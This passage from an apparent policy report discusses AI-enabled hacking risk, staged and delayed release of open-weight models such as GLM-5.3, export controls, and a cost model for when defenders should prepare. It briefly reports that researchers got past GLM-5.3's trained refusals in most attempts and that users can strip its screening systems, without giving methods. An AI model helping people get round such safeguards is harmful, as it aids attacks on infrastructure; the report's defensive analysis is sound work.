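One of their examples is a terrorist group that uses AI to attack a power grid. *Avoidance* makes an attack less likely, for instance through international agreements that help police trace and prosecute attackers. *Defence* makes an attack less likely to succeed, for instance by using AI to find and fix flaws in the grid's software. *Remedy* limits the damage once the power is off, with backup generators in hospitals and rehearsed plans for restarting the grid.

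Modest improvements at each stage add up. If avoidance prevents 30% of attempts, defence stops 30% of the remainder and remedy reduces the damage from each successful attack by 30%, the expected damage falls by about two-thirds (1 − 0.7³).

Bernardi and colleagues want governments to repeat a cycle of assessing risks, choosing responses, carrying them out and measuring the results. They warn that knowing about a danger is not enough, since societies took decades to act on the harms of smoking. They present adaptation as a complement to restrictions.

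### What has bought time so far

**Staged release and defender-first access.** A developer can give a model to a few users first and widen access gradually, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. Project Glasswing's first members had access for five to seven months before an open-weight model matched Mythos Preview. Withholding the model did not delay open models, except perhaps by denying their developers outputs to copy, but it did stop criminals from using Mythos Preview in the meantime. This was useful because the young man in Addis Ababa had easily got past the objections of earlier closed models.

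**Export controls.** Chinese developers have much less computing power than American ones. In June 2026 an American executive told Axios (*China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*, 2026) that China lacked the chips and data to build a competitive frontier model. Less than two months later, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which scored within three points of the best closed models on Artificial Analysis's general index. Nobody has measured how much of the open-weight lag is due to export controls. Unless Chinese developers would otherwise have taken the lead, the delay caused by the controls cannot be longer than the lag itself, which is about four to six months for general ability. Toner considers the controls useless for stopping somebody with eight chips in a basement, but more realistic for limiting who can build the largest computing clusters.

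**Earlier warning.** Defenders can also gain time, without restricting anyone, by learning sooner what is coming. By May 2024, nearly two years before Mythos Preview, the American research agencies DARPA and ARPA-H were funding work to protect infrastructure against AI that finds software flaws. Official tests of open models have come much later. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and CAISI completed its assessment on 8 July, by which time attackers could have had the model for three weeks. Developers could give earlier warning by reporting what they see during training. Z.ai wrote in its model card for GLM-5.3 that the model's cyber ability "developed faster than we expected" as training went on.

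### The two-week hold on GLM-5.3

On 14 August 2026, Z.ai said it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for about two weeks while it tested the model and strengthened its safeguards. Selected partners got access first. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, told Baptista and Chen that he knew of no Chinese laboratory that had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before.

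Z.ai published the weights on 28 August. According to the Chinese technology site IT Home, the licence requires a security review only from companies with more than $10 billion in annual revenue that want to offer the model to others as a service. Z.ai had added systems to screen requests and monitor the model's work, but people who run the model themselves can leave them out. The weights include the model's trained refusals, but Fasano and colleagues got past its safeguards in most of their simulated attempts. Z.ai acknowledged that it could not control what people did with the model. Users downloaded it about 410,000 times in one month from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and 37 compressed versions appeared there.

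The hold was too short for most outside testing. CAISI published its assessment on 17 September, almost three weeks after the weights came out. In late October, the security company Irregular reported that GLM-5.3 had completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, the best result the company had recorded for an open model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

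Two weeks is also short compared with most defensive work:

| Work | Time needed | Share that fits in two weeks | Share that fits in six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installing a finished Windows fix on company computers | About 11 days | All | All |
| A volunteer maintainer's usual time to respond to a reported flaw | 90 days | 16% | All |
| Updating factory controllers during yearly maintenance | 12 months | 4% | 50% |

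The delay was therefore useful mainly to organisations that already had a fix and only needed to install it. Z.ai's partners could also look for flaws during those two weeks, though any they found would still need fixing. Axios, citing a new disclosure site, reported Z.ai's claim that its GLM models had found more than 2,400 flaws, over 1,000 of them serious.

If Z.ai alone had withheld its model for longer, it could have gained at most another ten weeks, because Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is about as capable, on 4 November. Delays of many months require every leading open developer to take part. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) proposes that developers open a model in stages as they demonstrate its safety, but notes that no common standard exists. One company can freely publish a model of a kind that another considers too dangerous to release.

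Whether GLM-5.3 justified a longer delay is disputed. Three days after Z.ai's announcement, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned that open models with such skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". The DeepLearning.AI article *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* suggested that the alarm might exceed the threat, because Kimi K3 had failed to run an attacker's code on any of ExploitBench's 41 flaws. But Kimi K3 was worse at hacking than GLM-5.3, which later broke into six Firefox releases in tests. Brockman's concern about the model's ability was justified, though no serious attack had been publicly attributed to GLM-5.3 by early October.

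### What delay costs

Open weights let users keep their data private, adapt a model to their own work and go on using it whatever the developer decides. They also let outside researchers examine the model. Özcan and colleagues report that nearly 150,000 open generative AI projects were on the programming site GitHub in 2024, about twice as many as a year earlier, although they found few studies of the economic value of open models. Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI, Meta and over a hundred other companies signed an open letter supporting open weights, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*.

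Delay also harms some defenders. A small security team outside Anthropic's early-access programme gains nothing from the head start and has to wait for a model it can use. After its break-in, Hugging Face turned to GLM-5.2, which it could not have done if Z.ai had kept the weights private. A delay therefore helps most when developers use it to give many more defenders access.

### Deciding when the date is uncertain

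A defender with a wide forecast should not simply plan for the middle of it, because being late usually costs more than being early. Let *a* be the cost of each month of being ready too early, *b* the cost of each month of being ready too late, and *F* the probability that the capability has arrived by a given date. Postponing readiness by a month saves *a* if the capability has not arrived and costs *b* if it has. Postponing is worthwhile only while *a*(1 − *F*) is greater than *bF*, so the best date is when

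*F* = *a* / (*a* + *b*).

Suppose a hospital group thinks that cheap, capable hacking models will arrive in 6, 12, 18 or 24 months, with probabilities of 20%, 30%, 30% and 20%. Extra staff and monitoring cost $100,000 for each month they are in place before the models arrive. Each month the group goes without them after the models arrive costs $900,000 in expected losses. The formula gives a threshold of 10%, and the chance that the models arrive by month 6 is 20%, so the group should be ready by then.

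| Ready in month | Expected cost of being early | Expected cost of being late | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | $900,000 | $0 | $900,000 |
| 12 | $420,000 | $1,080,000 | $1,500,000 |
| 18 | $120,000 | $3,780,000 | $3,900,000 |
| 24 | $0 | $8,100,000 | $8,100,000 |

Aiming for the average date, month 15, would cost $2.7 million, three times as much as being ready in month 6. If a month of exposure also cost only $100,000, the best choice would be anywhere from month 12 to month 18.

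The same figures can be used to estimate the value of delaying the capability. If the group cannot be ready before month 12, a policy that delayed every possible arrival date by six months would reduce the group's expected losses by $1,080,000. A two-week delay would reduce them by $90,000.

Some measures call for more caution than others because they do more harm if taken too early. Backups and faster updates also protect against ordinary criminals, so installing them early wastes little. A ban on open weights would burden researchers, businesses and defenders from its first day, so it needs stronger evidence. The Astral Codex Ten essay argues for acting in advance only where waiting for a first, smaller disaster would be too late. It excludes hacking because governments would react long before the internet collapsed. It also predicts that AI will make biological attacks slightly more effective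 before it makes them vastly more effective, giving governments a warning. But it acknowledges that such attacks are so rare that none might happen between those two stages. That is a serious weakness, because biological defences take years to build and governments could not finish them in time after a warning.

The time needed to prepare also determines when to start. If the hospital group's project takes nine months, it cannot be ready by month 6 even if it starts today. The expected cost is $1.2 million if the group starts today, and rises by $100,000 for each of the first three months it waits. Waiting for a more precise forecast makes sense only if the group expects that forecast to save more than the delay costs.
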